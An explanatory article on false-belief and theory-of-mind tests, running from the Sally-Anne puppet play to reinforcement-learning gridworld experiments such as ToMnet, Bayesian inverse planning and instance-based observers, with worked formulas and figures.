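# False-belief and theory-of-mind tests for reinforcement-learning agents

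## What is a false-belief test, and how can an agent without language take one?

A false-belief test checks whether a subject can predict or exploit what another agent will do when that agent is mistaken about the world. Developmental psychologists built the first ones in the early 1980s to study children's theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Versions for apes and other animals followed. Since 2018, computer scientists have rebuilt the tests for artificial neural networks, often in small simulated worlds whose inhabitants learn from reward, an approach called reinforcement learning. Most of these networks have no language, so the experimenter cannot question them.

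### The Sally-Anne test and where it came from

The best-known version of the test is a short puppet play. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back for her marble, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. To give that answer, the child has to set aside their own knowledge of where the marble is. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two control questions that the child also answers: where the marble is now, and where it was at the start. A child who gets those wrong has not followed the story, so the experimenter can't draw any conclusion from the answer about Sally.

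The reasoning behind the play comes from a dispute about chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They called it a theory because mental states are not directly observable and can be used to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of an actor trying to reach bananas that were too high, outside the cage or behind a box. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah understood what the actor wanted and credited him with knowing how to get it. But the actor was never wrong about anything, so a chimpanzee who knows how to get bananas down from a ceiling could pick the photograph of a man on a box without attributing any belief to him.

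Several commentators, among them the philosopher Dennett (1978) in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, saw that a correct prediction doesn't show that a subject is following someone's belief when that belief is true. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task as a test*, set out the argument. Suppose Anne leaves the marble alone. A child who expects Sally to go to the basket may be thinking of Sally's belief, or may just know that the marble is there and expect people to go where the things they want are. If Anne moves the marble, a child who goes by its location will predict the box, while a child who goes by Sally's belief will predict the basket. A correct prediction then suggests that the child is following the belief. True beliefs are still useful as controls. If Sally watches the move, the right answer is the box, so a subject who always names the first hiding place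 fails.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the argument into an experiment in 1983. In one of their stories, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green cupboard while he is out. According to their abstract, reproduced in the *Theory of Mind* entry of PsychTable, a database of psychological traits, no child aged three to four pointed to the right place in both of the stories they heard, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the first location in only about a fifth of cases.

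Wimmer and Perner also had the mistaken character decide either to mislead a rival or to help a friend. Children who had understood where he would search correctly predicted where he would send the other person 85 per cent of the time. He would send the rival to the object's real location, which he believed was empty, so his lie would turn out to be true. He would send the friend to its old location. A child who gets this right is using both what the character believes and what he intends.

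In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) simplified the play for autistic children and introduced the characters Sally and Anne. Four of the twenty autistic children passed, a much smaller share than in the control groups of typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. Most later work copies this version, though computer scientists often date it to 1983.

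### Orders of belief, and ignorance

In the Sally-Anne test, the child attributes a first-order belief, or a belief about the world, to Sally, who thinks the marble is in the basket. A second-order belief is a belief about somebody's belief. Gross illustrates this with the same puppets in *Inferring mental states from animated faces in autism*, where Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. A test of this could let Sally see the move through the window without Anne noticing. Sally then knows where the marble is, but Anne doesn't realize that she knows, so a child who follows both beliefs will answer that Anne expects Sally to look in the basket. *John thinks that Mary thinks that…* tested whether children between five and ten could attribute second-order beliefs. Beliefs can be nested further, but Premack and Woodruff suggest that humans become uncomfortable at only about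 four steps.

Ignorance differs from false belief. A person who never saw where the marble went has no belief about where it is and may search anywhere or ask, whereas Sally goes straight to the wrong container. *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021), which reviews 21 tasks from research on humans and animals, suggests that attributing ignorance is probably easier than attributing a false belief. Bloom and German cite an experiment with two-year-olds, who are too young to pass the Sally-Anne test. An adult put a toy on a high shelf while the child's parent was either in the room or away. When the children later asked for help, they more often named the toy and gestured to its place if the parent had not seen the adult put it there.

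With only two containers, a subject can pass by assuming that anyone who missed the move will look in the wrong place, which requires a concept of ignorance but not of false belief. Adding a third, empty container prevents this, because there are then two wrong places to look, and Sally's belief determines which one she will try.

### Tests without words

Bloom and German point out that to answer the question, a child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that "where will Sally look?" does not mean "where should she look?". Three-year-olds also fail a task in which an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what the photograph shows, although nobody holds a false belief. Their failure on the Sally task may therefore have little to do with beliefs. Bloom and German conclude that we can learn a lot about a subject's concepts from success,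 but not necessarily from failure.

Dennett wanted to avoid verbal questions from the start. According to Neurodiving's *An Intellectualist Fossil*, the notes to a podcast episode featuring him as a guest, his idea for the test came from a puppet show he saw in 1964, and he thought experimenters should look for spontaneous behaviour such as laughter. Psychologists have since found several measures of spontaneous behaviour.

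One nonverbal measure is anticipatory looking, in which the experimenter records where the subject looks before the mistaken character acts. Call and Tomasello (2008), reviewing thirty years of work, found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others see and know, but none that they understand false beliefs. In a 2016 experiment, apes watched a man in a gorilla suit switch hiding places unseen by his pursuer. Conscious Entities' *Ape Interpretation* (2016) reports that when the pursuer returned, the apes looked to the original hiding place. An animal that tracks the pursuer's belief would be expected to look there, but so would one following a behaviour rule that links what someone last saw to where they will go.

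In a violation-of-expectation test, the experimenter shows the ending and then times how long the subject looks at it. Infants tend to look longer at what they did not expect, so if they look longer when Sally reaches into the box than when she reaches into the basket, this suggests that they expected her to reach into the basket. Mao and colleagues list both measures, along with spontaneous helping, and note that some researchers question how well the results replicate.

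The experimenter can also give the subject a choice whose reward depends on what somebody else believes. In competitive feeding, a subordinate animal chooses food according to what a dominant rival has seen. *Small-scale deceit* (1989) used a hide-and-seek board game with 50 children aged two and a half to five to test whether they would lead others into false beliefs without prompting.

These tests carry over fairly directly to neural networks. A network that predicts behaviour outputs a probability for each possible next action, and the experimenter can read these probabilities before the agent moves, much as they would note where a child looks. The standard measure of surprise is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to what then happened. For a network that learns from reward, the natural test is a choice that can earn a reward. Michelson and colleagues add that a simulation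 gives the experimenter information no laboratory can, such as an exact record of what each agent perceived and of everything the subject met in training. The disadvantage is that an untrained network lacks a child's common sense. It has to learn to recognise objects, remember them and find its way before a test of belief means anything, and whatever it learns in the process may also help it reach the right answer.

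### How a reinforcement-learning agent comes to be mistaken

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action at each step, and the world moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The usual setting is a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent can move up, down, left or right. The state is the position of everything on the board. The reward might be 1 for reaching a marble, with a small penalty for every step. This is a Markov decision process, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. The agent's policy is its rule, usually a neural network, for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward over time become more likely.

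An agent that sees the whole board at every step has no reason to be wrong about where the marble is. False beliefs require partial observability, which means the agent sees only part of the state, such as the few squares around it. The formal model of this setting is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent also needs memory, because the marble it saw ten steps ago may now be out of view. A recurrent network provides memory by carrying a list of numbers from each step to the next and updating them with every new observation, so the agent's choices can depend on the past.

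What an ideal agent would keep in that memory is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world given everything it has observed. Write *b*(*s*) for the probability it gives to state *s*. After an action *a* and a new observation *o*, the probability of each state *s′* becomes

*b′*(*s′*) ∝ P(*o* | *s′*) × Σₛ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*)

The sum gives the probability that the world moved into *s′*, given the states the agent thought possible. The factor before it weights that probability by how well *s′* fits what the agent now sees, and ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1.

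In these terms, Sally gives probability 1 to the marble being in the basket when she leaves. Suppose that, in the world where she learned, objects change place behind an agent's back one time in ten. When she returns, before she has looked anywhere, her belief state is 0.9 for the basket and 0.1 for the box. If the two are equally near, she expects more reward from going to the basket, so she goes there, but the marble is in the box. An agent holds a false belief, in this vocabulary, when its belief state concentrates on a state other than the actual one and it acts on that belief state. If Sally didn't know where the marble was, she would give each place probability 0.5. If she had seen the move through the window, she would give the box probability 1.

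Sally reasoned correctly from evidence that had gone out of date. The experimenter therefore has to keep unseen moves rare while the agent is learning. If objects were moved unseen nine times out of ten, a well-trained Sally would walk to the box, and there would be no false belief to predict.

Training rewards good actions but doesn't require the network to compute *b*. The network's memory may hold a rough substitute for *b*, or just enough information about the last sighting to send the agent back to the old location. In this research, "false belief" therefore means a representation, in any form, that differs from the actual state of the world and guides the agent's actions.

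### The mistaken agent, the observer and the acting agent

A network can have one of three roles in these experiments, and "agent" can refer to any of them. One role is Sally, the agent with the mistaken belief. A network in this role needs partial observability and some memory, but no theory of mind. When it walks to where the marble used to be, it shows that it can be wrong, which the test requires.

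The network can instead be an observer, like the child in the audience. It watches an agent and predicts what the agent will do, but does not act or earn reward in the gridworld. Its designers typically train it on records of many agents, correcting it whenever its predicted action differs from the one the agent took. The test is whether it predicts that a mistaken agent will go to the old place and that an agent that saw the move will go to the new one.

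The agent can also act alongside Sally, with a reward that depends on what she sees, believes or does. A rival who also wants the marble can take its time getting to the box while Sally heads for the basket, but has to hurry if she saw the move. A partner who shares in her success does better to show her the box. In either case, the training signal is the acting agent's own reward, and training doesn't require the network to output predictions about Sally. Any policy that earns the reward is sufficient, including one that responds to where Sally was facing without representing anything about what she thinks.

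Michelson and colleagues remark that the line between observing and taking part is not always clear, and that many tasks could be run either way. One network can also fill two roles at once. A rival that sees only part of the board may itself be wrong about where the marble is or whether Sally was looking. If it then makes the wrong choice, the cause may be its own false belief rather than an inability to allow for Sally's, so an experimenter has to check what the rival had seen before scoring the trial as a failure of theory of mind.

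## How did a neural observer pass a Sally-Anne test in a gridworld?

ToMnet is a neural network that watches agents move around a gridworld and predicts what they will do next. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues at DeepMind built it and gave it a version of the Sally-Anne test. Sally was played by agents trained with reinforcement learning that could see only a few squares around them. Sometimes the object they wanted moved while it was out of their view. ToMnet could see the whole maze, including the object's new position, but still predicted that the agents would head for the old position.

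### Learning to predict an unfamiliar agent

Earlier researchers had usually specified a model of how a rational agent behaves, then used it to infer an agent's goals and beliefs from its actions. Rabinowitz and colleagues designed their network, ToMnet, to learn its own model. They used meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related problems until it can solve a new one from very little data. Here, each problem is a new agent. ToMnet receives recordings of a few past episodes, each a single run through one maze, and predicts what the same agent will do in a different maze. Its input includes every wall, object and move, but not what the agent wants, how far the agent can see or what its policy is.

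ToMnet's weights, which stay fixed after training, encode what the agents have in common. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this its general theory of mind. ToMnet also computes an embedding for each agent, a short list of numbers that summarises what is distinctive about that agent, which they call its agent-specific theory of mind. The general theory of mind is like a Bayesian prior, and the agent-specific one is like a posterior.

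Their simplest experiment shows the difference. The agents ignored their surroundings and chose among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with fixed probabilities. These probabilities varied from agent to agent, and a parameter α set how lopsided they tended to be. After a single move to the left, the ideal estimate of the probability that the same agent will go left again is

(1 + α) / (1 + 5α)

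This comes to 0.96 in a population with α = 0.01, where nearly every agent strongly favors one move, and 0.25 in a population with α = 3, where agents mix their moves. The second value is barely above the 0.2 of a random guess. ToMnet's estimates came close to the ideal ones in each population it trained on, although it wasn't given the formula.

ToMnet also learned to infer goals. When each agent preferred one of four objects, ToMnet inferred the preference from past behaviour and predicted where the agent would go in a new maze. In the conference version of the paper, Rabinowitz and colleagues report that its accuracy was comparable to that of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers agents' rewards by assuming they are roughly rational. They then gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for every step, so that these agents generally took the nearest object. ToMnet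 predicted that an agent that had made a long detour to an orange object would choose orange again, but it was less certain about the preferences of an agent that had taken the closest object. These agents could see the whole maze, so the experiments did not involve belief, but predicting where a mistaken agent will go also requires knowing its goal.

### The three modules

ToMnet consists of a character net, a mental state net and a prediction net. The character net takes the agent's past episodes. It processes each one separately and adds up the results:

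*e*_char = Σⱼ *f*(τⱼ)

Here τⱼ is the record of states and actions in past episode *j*, *f* is the learned network, and *e*_char is the character embedding. In the false-belief experiments, the embedding consisted of eight numbers, which could encode the agent's preferred object or how far the agent can see.

The mental state net takes as input the current episode up to the previous step and, in the general design, the character embedding. Its output, *e*_mental, has 32 numbers for each of the 121 squares on the board, so it preserves the board's layout and can store where things were earlier in the episode. Rabinowitz and colleagues named the module for what they hoped it would do, but its design doesn't force it to represent beliefs. It might hold any summary of recent events that helps with prediction.

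The prediction net takes both embeddings and the current map. It gives a probability for each of the five possible next actions, and a probability for each object that the agent will have consumed it by the end of the episode. It also predicts the agent's successor representation, which measures how much time the agent will spend on each square from now on, with later visits counting for less:

SR(*s*) = (1/*Z*) Σₖ γᵏ × I(the agent is on square *s* after *k* more steps)

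I(…) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and *Z* makes the values add up to 1. The discount γ determines how much later visits count. A visit ten steps away has a weight of about 0.001 when γ = 0.5, so the measure covers only the next few moves. With γ = 0.99, that weight rises to 0.90, and the measure covers most of the rest of the episode. ToMnet predicted the measure for γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

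The researchers trained all three modules together by comparing these predictions with what the agent went on to do. The penalty for an action prediction was −log *p*, the measure of surprise described earlier. Training ran for two million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million in all.

### Blind agents, sighted agents and agents with memory

Before testing for false belief, Rabinowitz and colleagues checked whether ToMnet could tell apart agents that perceive and remember different things. The agents moved through mazes of 11 by 11 squares with up to six randomly placed walls. Each maze held a star as a subgoal and four other objects. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the star and another 1 for reaching its preferred object. Reaching any of the four objects ended the episode, so an agent that wanted both rewards had to visit the star first. Each step reduced the reward by 0.005.

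There were three "species" of agent. Blind agents could not observe the maze and had only their previous actions and rewards, which they accumulated in a recurrent memory. Sighted agents without memory saw a window of 5 by 5 squares centred on themselves and reacted to whatever was in it. Sighted agents with memory had the same window but could also remember what they had seen. Only this last species can play Sally, since the role requires remembering what was seen.

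The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents, 40 of each species, and tested it on another 120. Without species labels, it correctly predicted that blind agents would carry on until they hit a wall and then turn, that sighted agents without memory would take objects opportunistically, and that those with memory would explore the interior and look for the star. It also separated the memoryless agents into two groups the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls by the left-hand rule and one that used the right-hand rule. This grouping appeared after the researchers added a penalty that limited how much information the character embedding could carry.

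The researchers also trained versions of ToMnet with parts missing to see what each module contributed. On unfamiliar agents, the average penalty for predicting the next action was 1.12 with neither embedding, 0.98 with the mental state net alone, 0.86 with the character net alone and 0.73 with both. A penalty of 1.12 corresponds to giving the agent's true action a probability of about 0.33, and a penalty of 0.73 to about 0.48. When the researchers replaced the complete network's mental state embeddings with ones from the wrong examples, the penalty rose from 0.73 to 1.20. ToMnet was therefore using the history of the current episode to predict the next move. That history helped little in predicting which object an agent would end up with. Adding the mental state net to the character net reduced that penalty only from 0.16 to 0.14.

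### Giving the agents something to be wrong about

Rabinowitz and colleagues made false beliefs possible by adding a random event to the mazes in which the agents learned. When an agent stepped on the star, the four other objects had a 0.1 probability of instantly swapping places at random. An agent with a 5 by 5 window could see two squares in each direction. If a swap happened entirely outside the window, the agent received the same observation as if nothing had happened.

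Consider an agent that prefers the blue object. It passes the blue object, walks on until that object is out of view and steps on the star. It sees no swap. If all permutations of the four objects are equally likely, a swap leaves the blue object in place one time in four. The probability that the object is still where the agent saw it is therefore

0.9 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.925

and each of the other three locations has a probability of 0.025. If the object is six steps away, going back costs 0.03 for a 0.925 chance of a reward of 1. The agent will also see from two squares away whether the blue object has gone, and can then look elsewhere. Returning is a good bet. In 7.5 per cent of such cases the blue object will have moved, and the agent will be acting reasonably on a false belief.

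What the agent sees near the star can change these odds. If one of the other three objects is inside its window and stays put, the probability that the blue object is still in its old location rises to about 0.98, because a swap would have left that other object in place only a quarter of the time. If a different unwanted object appears in that spot instead, a swap has certainly happened, and the probability falls to 1/3. A well-informed observer would have to account for this evidence as well as for whether the agent could see the blue object's location.

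These are the beliefs of an ideal agent, but the trained agents were competent rather than optimal, as Rabinowitz and colleagues note. Their behaviour after a hidden swap follows partly from the design, because a network that receives the same observations has the same memory and assigns the same probabilities to its next actions. The agents corrected themselves over the following steps, having learned that swaps sometimes happen.

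For the main false-belief experiments, ToMnet trained on 40 sighted agents with memory and was tested on 40 others. It saw four past episodes of each agent. The 40 test agents came from only ten independently trained networks, none of which ToMnet had observed before. For each type of agent, the researchers had trained networks from 33 random starting points, kept the 20 that earned the most reward and divided these into ten for training ToMnet and ten for testing it. They turned each ten into 40 by rearranging the object channels in the networks' input, so that an agent that had learned to seek blue would now seek pink, for example. The test agents had the same architecture as the training agents and had learned the same task by the same method.

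### The hand-built Sally-Anne test

The researchers then designed scenarios that follow the puppet play. An agent sees its preferred blue object, leaves it to reach the star, and then has to return for the blue object. The random swap corresponds to Anne moving the marble. Mao and colleagues match the steps of the two tests this way and describe an exchange of positions as the essence of such simulations.

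Rabinowitz and colleagues forced the agents along a fixed path, so that each one reached the star in the intended way. They varied the length of the path, which determined whether the blue object's original location was still inside the window when the swap happened. Without a swap, the best next move was to the left, back towards the object. They measured how much a swap reduced the probability of that move:

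Δπ_L = [π(left | no swap) − π(left | swap)] / π(left | no swap) × 100%

Suppose an agent turns left with probability 0.8 when nothing has moved. If it sees the swap and the probability falls to 0.2, the reduction is 75 per cent. If the swap happens out of view, the probability stays at 0.8 and the reduction is zero. The visible swap is the true-belief control. The researchers computed the same reduction from ToMnet's predictions and compared it with the agent's.

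A swap sharply reduced the agents' probability of going left when the original location was within two squares, but had no effect when it was farther away. ToMnet predicted this pattern. Its input included the current map, which showed the blue object in its new position, so it couldn't have got the right answer by assuming that agents walk towards their preferred object. For a distant swap, it had to give little weight to the object's current position. It could get the old position from the record of the episode, which reached the prediction net through the mental state net.

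The researchers presented the result as a pair of graphs and did not set a pass mark. A flat line shows that ToMnet predicted a distant swap would make no difference, but not how confidently it predicted that the agent would go back. If ToMnet had given turning left a probability of only 0.3, with or without the swap, the reduction would still have been zero.

### Swaps in ordinary mazes

Because the scenarios were artificial, Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested ToMnet in the usual randomly generated mazes. They let each agent behave normally until it reached the star, and kept the episodes in which it had seen its preferred object on the way. They then created two versions of the maze from the moment the agent reached the star, one with a swap and one without.

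In a random maze, the way back may lie in any direction, so they needed a measure that didn't depend on the agent turning left. They chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If *P* is the agent's distribution over its next actions without a swap, *Q* the distribution with one, and *M* the average of the two, then

D_JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ D_KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ D_KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

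where D_KL(*P* ‖ *M*) = Σₐ *P*(*a*) log [*P*(*a*)/*M*(*a*)], with the sum running over the actions *a*. If the swap changes nothing, the divergence is 0. If it reverses the odds between two actions from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.53 bits, and the maximum is 1 bit. The better-known D_KL on its own can become very large when one distribution gives almost no probability to something that the other considers possible. Rabinowitz and colleagues found it less stable for that reason, although it generally gave similar results.

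The agents often changed course after a swap within two squares and never did so immediately after one they couldn't see. ToMnet again predicted that nearby swaps would matter much more than distant ones. But its predicted effect shrank gradually with distance instead of dropping to zero at the edge of the agents' window, so it predicted some effect even for swaps the agents couldn't have seen. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this a soft observability boundary, and it means ToMnet hadn't learned exactly what the agents could see.

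ToMnet's predictions over longer horizons were also roughly correct. A hidden swap doesn't change the agent's next move, but it does change the agent's later path, because the agent eventually finds that the object is gone. ToMnet predicted these corrections in its successor representations.

The natural test covers many more situations than the hand-built one, but it is less specific. The divergence measures how much a distribution changes but ignores the direction. An observer could therefore predict a change of the right size after a visible swap, yet predict that the agent would go towards the wrong object. This test is good evidence that ToMnet had learned when a swap would affect an agent. Evidence that it predicted the agent would go back to a particular place comes mainly from the scenarios with a known route home.

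### Agents with different fields of view, and training without swaps

An observer trained only on agents with the same window can learn one boundary and apply it to every agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues made the task harder by training ToMnet on a mixed population with windows from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. ToMnet had to infer from an agent's past behaviour how far it could see, then use this to predict how it would respond to a swap. It predicted that agents with larger windows would be sensitive to swaps farther away, so its predictions for the same swap could differ between agents, which would be impossible with a single fixed boundary.

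The agents with the smallest windows reacted more strongly to swaps on adjacent squares than agents with larger windows did. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that an agent with a 3 by 3 window has to respond at once, because a single step may take the object out of view. An agent that sees farther can wait a step or two, and such agents often reacted slowly.

In another experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet only on episodes without swaps, although the agents it observed were the same as before and had themselves learned in mazes with swaps. When the test included swaps, ToMnet's predictions showed qualitatively the same pattern as before. The researchers considered this their most surprising result. They concluded that an observer can learn that agents act on their own representations of the world just by watching competent agents with partial observability. They did not attribute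 the result to ToMnet's architecture, which they described as very straightforward.

Even in a maze where the objects never move, an agent may walk past a turning that leads to its favourite object if the object is outside its field of view, then change direction once it sees the object. An observer that sees enough of this behaviour could learn that things the agent hasn't seen don't affect its next move. It could then apply that lesson to a swap the agent doesn't see, although it might instead have learned only to discount whatever is far from the agent.

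The original ToMnet succeeded after training without swaps, so it can't have memorised the right answers for hidden swaps. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin built a later version without the mental state net, described in a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They give no figures, but attribute its success largely to pattern recognition and targeted training, with about a tenth of the training data devoted to false-belief scenarios. Targeted training can't explain the original ToMnet's result, but more general pattern recognition still could.

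### Adding a belief read-out

ToMnet had so far predicted only behaviour. It had no output for where an agent thought the blue object was, and a belief that did not affect the agent's actions would not have shown up in the data. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore extended it to predict beliefs directly.

For this the researchers needed a record of what the agents believed. They had given each agent with memory an additional output, a probability distribution over the location of each of the four objects and the star. Each distribution had 122 entries, one for every square and one for the object's absence. During the agents' training, the researchers penalised these distributions for departing from the true locations. In the worked example, an agent that saw no swap should ideally assign 0.925 to the blue object's old square and 0.025 to each of the other three locations.

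The agent's reports come from the same memory that drives its policy, but the policy doesn't use them, so a trained agent would behave exactly the same without them. The reporting task may still have influenced the agents during training, because its penalty was part of the training signal for that memory and so favoured keeping track of the objects. Training on reward alone would have favoured this less.

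ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements. The reports served only as training targets. ToMnet predicted that a visible swap would change an agent's reported belief and that a hidden swap would not. It predicted changes from more distant swaps for agents with 9 by 9 windows than for agents with smaller ones, again with a soft boundary. Its character embeddings separated blind agents and agents with 3 by 3 windows from the rest, but barely distinguished 7 by 7 from 9 by 9. These last two kinds may have behaved too similarly in the past to tell apart, or distinguishing them may have done little to improve ToMnet's predictions.

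The read-out shows that an observer can infer from an agent's movements what the agent would report about the world. It is weaker evidence about how ToMnet predicts actions. ToMnet predicts beliefs and actions in separate branches of its prediction net, which share their earlier layers, so it does not derive the action from a predicted belief, as the child in the puppet play supposedly does. The shared layers might contain something that both predictions use, but accurate outputs from the two branches can't establish that.

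### Simplifications

Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that teaching the network about beliefs in this way probably won't scale, because training ToMnet required the agents' own reports as correct answers, and people rarely have such a complete record of what others think. They suggest that humans might learn partly from access to some of their own mental states, even if that access is biased and noisy. No observer could predict another agent's beliefs about every aspect of a realistic world, so the researchers propose a summary of those beliefs that the observer could query as needed.

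ToMnet had a full view of the gridworld, just as a child watching the puppets sees the whole scene. In ordinary life, an observer may not know whether someone else saw an event, or may have missed it too. An observer with a partial view would have to infer the state of the world and the other agent's belief about it together. Rabinowitz and colleagues left this case for future work.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested ToMnet only in gridworlds. Revell (2018), in *DeepMind AI is learning to understand the ‘thoughts’ of others*, reported that Alan Wagner of the Georgia Tech Research Institute thought the 11 by 11 grid too simplistic to support the claim that the researchers had captured theory of mind. The grid removes much of the difficulty of recognising objects and locating an agent. That makes the experiment easier to control, but the result can't show that the same method would work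 in a 3D scene. Rabinowitz and colleagues name 3D scenes as a next step. They also wanted to put ToMnet inside agents that have to act among others, since the version they tested only observed and did not act on its predictions.

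## What other kinds of observer predict action from false belief?

ToMnet had no built-in concept of belief, so it had to learn from examples how an agent's limited view affects its choices. Mao and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger, who calculated that an infant who learned to infer goals this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day for six months. Other researchers have designed observers with more built in, from a complete model of how beliefs lead to actions to a better memory for what the agent did.

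### Bayesian theory of mind

A Bayesian observer starts with a model of an agent that sees part of the world, forms beliefs, and plans its actions to get what it wants. The observer then works backwards from the actions it sees to infer which beliefs and desires would have produced them, a method called inverse planning.

*Intuitive Theories of Mind* (Baker, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2006) applied Bayesian inference to the classic false-belief task, but with parameters specific to that task. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) replaced those parameters with a general model of the agent as a POMDP, the formal model of acting under partial observability.

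In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) describe a hungry student looking for lunch. When he leaves his office, he can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides a Lebanese truck. He walks past the Korean truck, sees the Lebanese one, and goes back to the Korean truck. Sixteen people who watched this judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had believed that the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. The Mexican truck wasn't on campus that day, so they were explaining his path by a false belief about something absent from the scene. The paper's Bayesian observer made the same inference.

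For a single action *A*, the 2017 version of the inference is

P(*B*, *D*, *O*, *S* | *A*) ∝ P(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × P(*B*₁ | *O*, *B*₀) × P(*O* | *S*) × P(*B*₀, *D*, *S*)

*B*₀ and *B*₁ are the agent's beliefs before and after it looks around (*B* stands for both), *D* is its desires, *O* is what it sees, and *S* is the actual situation. The last factor is the observer's prior. The other three describe, from right to left, what an agent would see in that situation, how it would update its beliefs, and how it would then act. The observer assumes that agents usually but not always choose the best action, and that they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the value the agent expects from that action. A higher β means fewer mistakes.

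Suppose Sally leaves a marble in the basket and a ball in the box, and Anne swaps them. The observer knows where both toys are now, but not which one Sally wants or whether she saw the swap through the window. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to her wanting the marble and, independently, 0.3 to her having seen the swap. Sally assigns a value of 1 to going to the container where she thinks the toy she wants is, and 0 to going to the other. With β = 2.2, she chooses the higher-valued option about nine times in ten. Sally then goes to the basket.

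| Toy she wants | Saw the swap? | Prior | Chance of going to the basket | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | No | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.504 | 0.85 |
| Marble | Yes | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.04 |
| Ball | No | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| Ball | Yes | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.09 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.596, gives the posteriors. The probability that Sally missed the swap rises from 0.7 to 0.87, and the probability that she wants the marble rises from 0.8 to 0.89. The main rival explanation is that she saw the swap and wants the ball. If she then finds the ball, leaves it and goes to the box, the same calculation raises the two probabilities to 0.94 and 0.99. Her second move makes the rival explanation much less likely, much as the student's return to the Korean truck rules out a preference for Lebanese food.

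The same model also predicts what Sally will do in the ordinary Sally-Anne test. Given that Sally wants the marble and missed the swap, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to her going to the basket. If she saw the swap, the probability falls to 0.1. The model needs no training on swaps because its prediction follows from the rules for seeing, believing and acting.

The food-truck experiments tested the harder inference from actions back to beliefs. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the agent liked each truck and what he had believed about the hidden parking space. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared the full model with two simpler ones. In one, the agent knew where every truck was, so he could not hold a false belief. In the other, he started with a belief but never updated it. The full model matched people's ratings substantially better than either. In 2017, Baker and colleagues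 also compared the full model with one that converted the agent's movements directly into ratings, and the full model again matched people's judgements more accurately.

These comparisons measure agreement with people. The student was an animated triangle following a path that the experimenters had chosen, so it had no actual beliefs to check the attributions against. The results are evidence about how people attribute beliefs. They show that an explicit model of belief can reproduce those attributions, but not that it would correctly predict a trained agent's behavior.

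The 2017 model also covers a case that Rabinowitz and colleagues left for future work, in which the observer can't see everything either. If the student goes behind the building and doesn't come back, an observer who can't see the far parking space can infer that a truck is parked there and that he prefers it to the Korean one.

This requires a lot of calculation. In 2011, Baker and colleagues allowed seven possible values for how much the agent liked each truck. With three trucks, that made 343 possible sets of desires, and the observer had to solve a planning problem for each one.

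### Predicting from remembered instances

Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) objected that people don't calculate like this. Their observer is based on instance-based learning theory, a psychological account of how people make decisions from experience. It stores instances, each of which records a state, an action and the outcome. An instance is easier to retrieve if the observer has met it recently or often. Its activation is

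*A*ᵢ = ln Σ (*t* − *t′*)^(−*d*) + noise

where *t* is the present time, the sum runs over the times *t′* when the observer met that instance, and *d*, usually 0.5, sets how fast memories fade. The probability of retrieving an instance is proportional to exp(*A*ᵢ/τ). The observer then blends the outcomes:

*V* = Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the retrieval probability and *x*ᵢ the outcome. Suppose the observer has two memories of going left from a particular square, one from the previous time step with an outcome of 1 and one from four steps ago with an outcome of 0. Without noise, their activations are 0 and −0.69. If τ = 0.35, the recent memory has a retrieval probability of 0.88, so the value of going left is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for a plain average.

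Nguyen and Gonzalez turned this model into an observer by filling its memory with another agent's paths. The observer used the objects the agent had taken to infer which one it was seeking, then predicted the agent's behaviour in a new gridworld.

Nguyen and Gonzalez's false-belief test closely followed ToMnet's, and a swap could happen when the agent reached the star. The agent's preferred blue object was between one and five squares away, and the agent could see a swap within two squares. They tested 100 agents of each of three kinds: reinforcement learners, agents with the same instance-based memory as the observer, and agents that moved at random. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much a swap changed where each agent ended up, and compared it with the divergence the observer predicted.

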